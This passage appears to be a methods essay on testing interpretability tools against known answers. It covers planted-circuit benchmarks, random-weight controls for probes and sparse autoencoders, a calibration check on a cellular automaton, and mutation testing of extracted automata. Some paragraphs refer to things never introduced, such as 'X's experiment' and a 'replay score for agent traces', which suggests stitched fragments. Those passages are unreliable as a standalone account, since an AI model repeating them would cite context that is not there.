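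Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to add 30 cases to the benchmark and kept the 8 that passed their check. They trained a graph neural network on some of the known circuits to predict which connections belong to the circuit in other cases. They scored it by the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946. A control with no exchange of information between connections scored 0.926, and a method that worked on each case separately, without learning from known circuits, scored 0.950. The graph structure may help a little, but most of the score does not depend on it.

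Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. A planted-answer test can therefore show that a method works on networks made for testing, but how well it works on other networks remains a matter of judgement.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks need the same kind of test. In its example, a probe on a language model with random weights could predict with some accuracy whether film reviews were positive.

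As a remedy, it proposes running the complete analysis on the same architecture with random weights and reporting the trained network's score relative to the random network's. Other controls are narrower. For instance, randomising one block of the network tests whether the finding depends on that block, and using a partly trained network shows when in training the finding appears.

Some published scores do poorly on this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It scored explanations of these features by how well they predicted where the features occur in text. Explanations for randomised transformers scored much closer to those for trained transformers than to a control expected to perform at chance.

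Other methods do better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for meaningful features in individual dimensions of a model's activations. With random weights, its procedure found none of 175 features in two of the models and 11 in the third, Mistral 7B. But the average scores stayed above the chance level of 0.5. For Mistral 7B they were 0.679 with random weights and 0.844 after training, so the random model had about half of the trained model's lead over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between the vectors that represent input words, which survive the random layers. The control used only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the count of 11 would vary between seeds.

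Dai and colleagues also gave sequences from hidden Markov models to pre-trained language models and used a linear probe to read the belief from the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B. As a control, they shuffled the beliefs among the activations in the training data, refitted the probe and tested it on correctly matched pairs. A sound probe should then do no better than guessing the average belief. They show the result as a graph, without numbers.

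This control can expose a probe so flexible that it fits anything, but it can't show that the network learned to compute beliefs. The untrained transformers in X's experiment would pass it, because their activations carry information about the belief and shuffling destroys the connection. Dai and colleagues used interventions to support the stronger claim. In one language model, OLMo-2-1B, the probe decoded the belief well, but replacing the activations did not change the predictions as expected.

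When an automaton is extracted from an untrained network, its agreement with the planted process should be lower than for a trained network, and so should any score offered as evidence that training created the states. Fidelity need not be lower, because an untrained network may accept every string, and a one-state DFA that does the same describes it perfectly.

### A check that had to give zero

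An identity check helps find mistakes in code, and a control can show that the check is able to fail. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) uses both. The experiment places words or word-pieces in a ring, and a language model repeatedly replaces each one based on its neighbours. Vera Zúñiga runs two rings that differ in one place, using the same random numbers for both, and measures how the difference, or damage, spreads.

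Before using language models, Vera Zúñiga tested the program on the Domany–Kinzel automaton, a ring of cells that are on or off. If exactly one of a cell's two neighbours is on, the cell switches on with probability $p_1$. If both are on, it switches on with probability $p_2$. If both are off, it goes off.

When $p_2 = 0$, the damage can be predicted cell by cell from theory. Both copies use the same random number $u$ for a given cell. If $u < p_1$, the cell in each copy switches on when exactly one of its neighbours is on, so the copies then differ at that cell exactly when they differed at one neighbour but not both. If $u \ge p_1$, the cell goes off in both copies and any difference there disappears. The damage therefore follows the same rule as the automaton, with the same $p_1$. The program matched this prediction at every cell for six values of $p_1$, with three seeds each, on a ring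 of 4,096 cells over 1,500 steps.

This argument fails when $p_2$ is above 0, because whether damage spreads then also depends on which neighbours are on. Vera Zúñiga ran the same comparison with $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.5$ and found 16 mismatches. If that run was as large as the others, the mismatches affected only a few cells per million, so a test that tolerated small errors would have missed them. The zeros show that the program indexes cells, shares random numbers and updates the ring correctly. Vera Zúñiga presents them as calibration, and they are not evidence about language models.

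Known answers also caught errors later in the project. Four conclusions had to be withdrawn, one of them because its test could not distinguish the competing hypotheses even on a system where the answer was known. In another case, a program reported a correlation of 0.829 between the growth of damage and a quantity whose 24 measured values were all exactly zero. A constant can't correlate with anything, but the program had ranked the equal values by their position in the list, so it was measuring the correlation between damage growth and list order.

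One of the project's most precise results described the probe rather than the models. At low temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most likely word, the ring suddenly fills up with one token. Vera Zúñiga had measured the critical temperature to three decimal places, but the effect depended on how the ring was set up, not on the language model's family or size. To find the source of such a result, one can keep the method fixed and change the network, then keep the network fixed and change the method. If an extraction returns five states from every network, that number probably comes from the extraction method.

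### Damaging the extracted model on purpose

Programmers use *mutation testing* to find out how well their tests catch errors. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small error, such as a "less than" changed to "greater than", and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test. If many copies pass every test, the tests would probably miss real errors of the same kind.

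The same can be done with an extracted automaton. Suppose a network accepts exactly the strings without a 0 (Tomita's language 1), and the extracted DFA is correct. It has two states, "only 1s so far", which accepts, and "seen a 0", which rejects. There are six ways to redirect one transition or change one state's answer. The table shows how likely a test on 100 random strings of length 10 is to notice each:

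| Damage | What the DFA now accepts | Strings of length 10 it gets wrong | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state stays put on 0 | everything | 1,023 of 1,024 | nearly 100% |
| First state moves to the second on 1 | only the empty string | 1 of 1,024 | 9% |
| Second state returns to the first on 0 | an even number of 0s | 511 of 1,024 | nearly 100% |
| Second state returns to the first on 1 | strings ending in 1, and the empty string | 511 of 1,024 | nearly 100% |
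| First state rejects | nothing | 1 of 1,024 | 9% |
| Second state accepts | everything | 1,023 of 1,024 | nearly 100% |

The test usually misses the two faults that make the DFA reject every string of length 10. This is the base-rate problem of language 1, but here the tester discovers it without having anticipated it. With one string of ten 1s added, the test catches all six faults.

A scoring rule can miss errors even with a good set of inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 rules for scoring a short description of what activates a neuron. In one test they deleted half of the labels marking where the described concept occurs, and in the other they added false labels. A rule passed if its score fell. Only five rules passed both tests.

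Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common score, the share of activating pictures that fit the description, is a perfect 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", because all three activating pictures show animals. Another, the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, gives "dog" a perfect score. Dividing the number of pictures that do both by the number that do either gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". The replay score for agent traces had the same weakness as the first score, since an automaton that accepts any sequence of actions scored 1.000. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing their tests as a minimum requirement, because a score can detect large errors like these and still miss smaller ones.

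Detecting rare faults takes more inputs. The parity DFA can be altered to give the wrong answer on every string that begins with a particular ten-symbol sequence, such as 0110100110, and the right answer on all others. Fourteen states are enough: ten to follow the sequence, two for normal counting and two for counting with the answers reversed. Among random strings with at least ten symbols, one in 1,024 begins this way, so $n$ strings reveal the fault with probability $1 - (1023/1024)^n$, which is about 9% for 100 strings and 95% for 3,000. The altered DFA would therefore usually get a perfect score on 100 strings.

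The tester can build all 1,024 versions of this fault, one for each possible beginning, and count how many the test detects. The test detects a version only if at least one test string starts with that version's sequence, so 100 random strings detect about 95 of the 1,024. One string for each beginning detects them all, whereas random sampling would need about 7,700 strings on average. If each damaged DFA were wrong on only half of the strings with its beginning, one string per beginning would miss about half of the faults. The mutation score covers only the kinds of damage the tester included.

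Some deliberate errors don't change a model's output. One example is redirecting a transition in van Rossem and Saxe's large parity automaton to a redundant copy of its original target state. The tester should leave such errors out of the mutation score for a test of fidelity, but a comparison of internal states should detect them.
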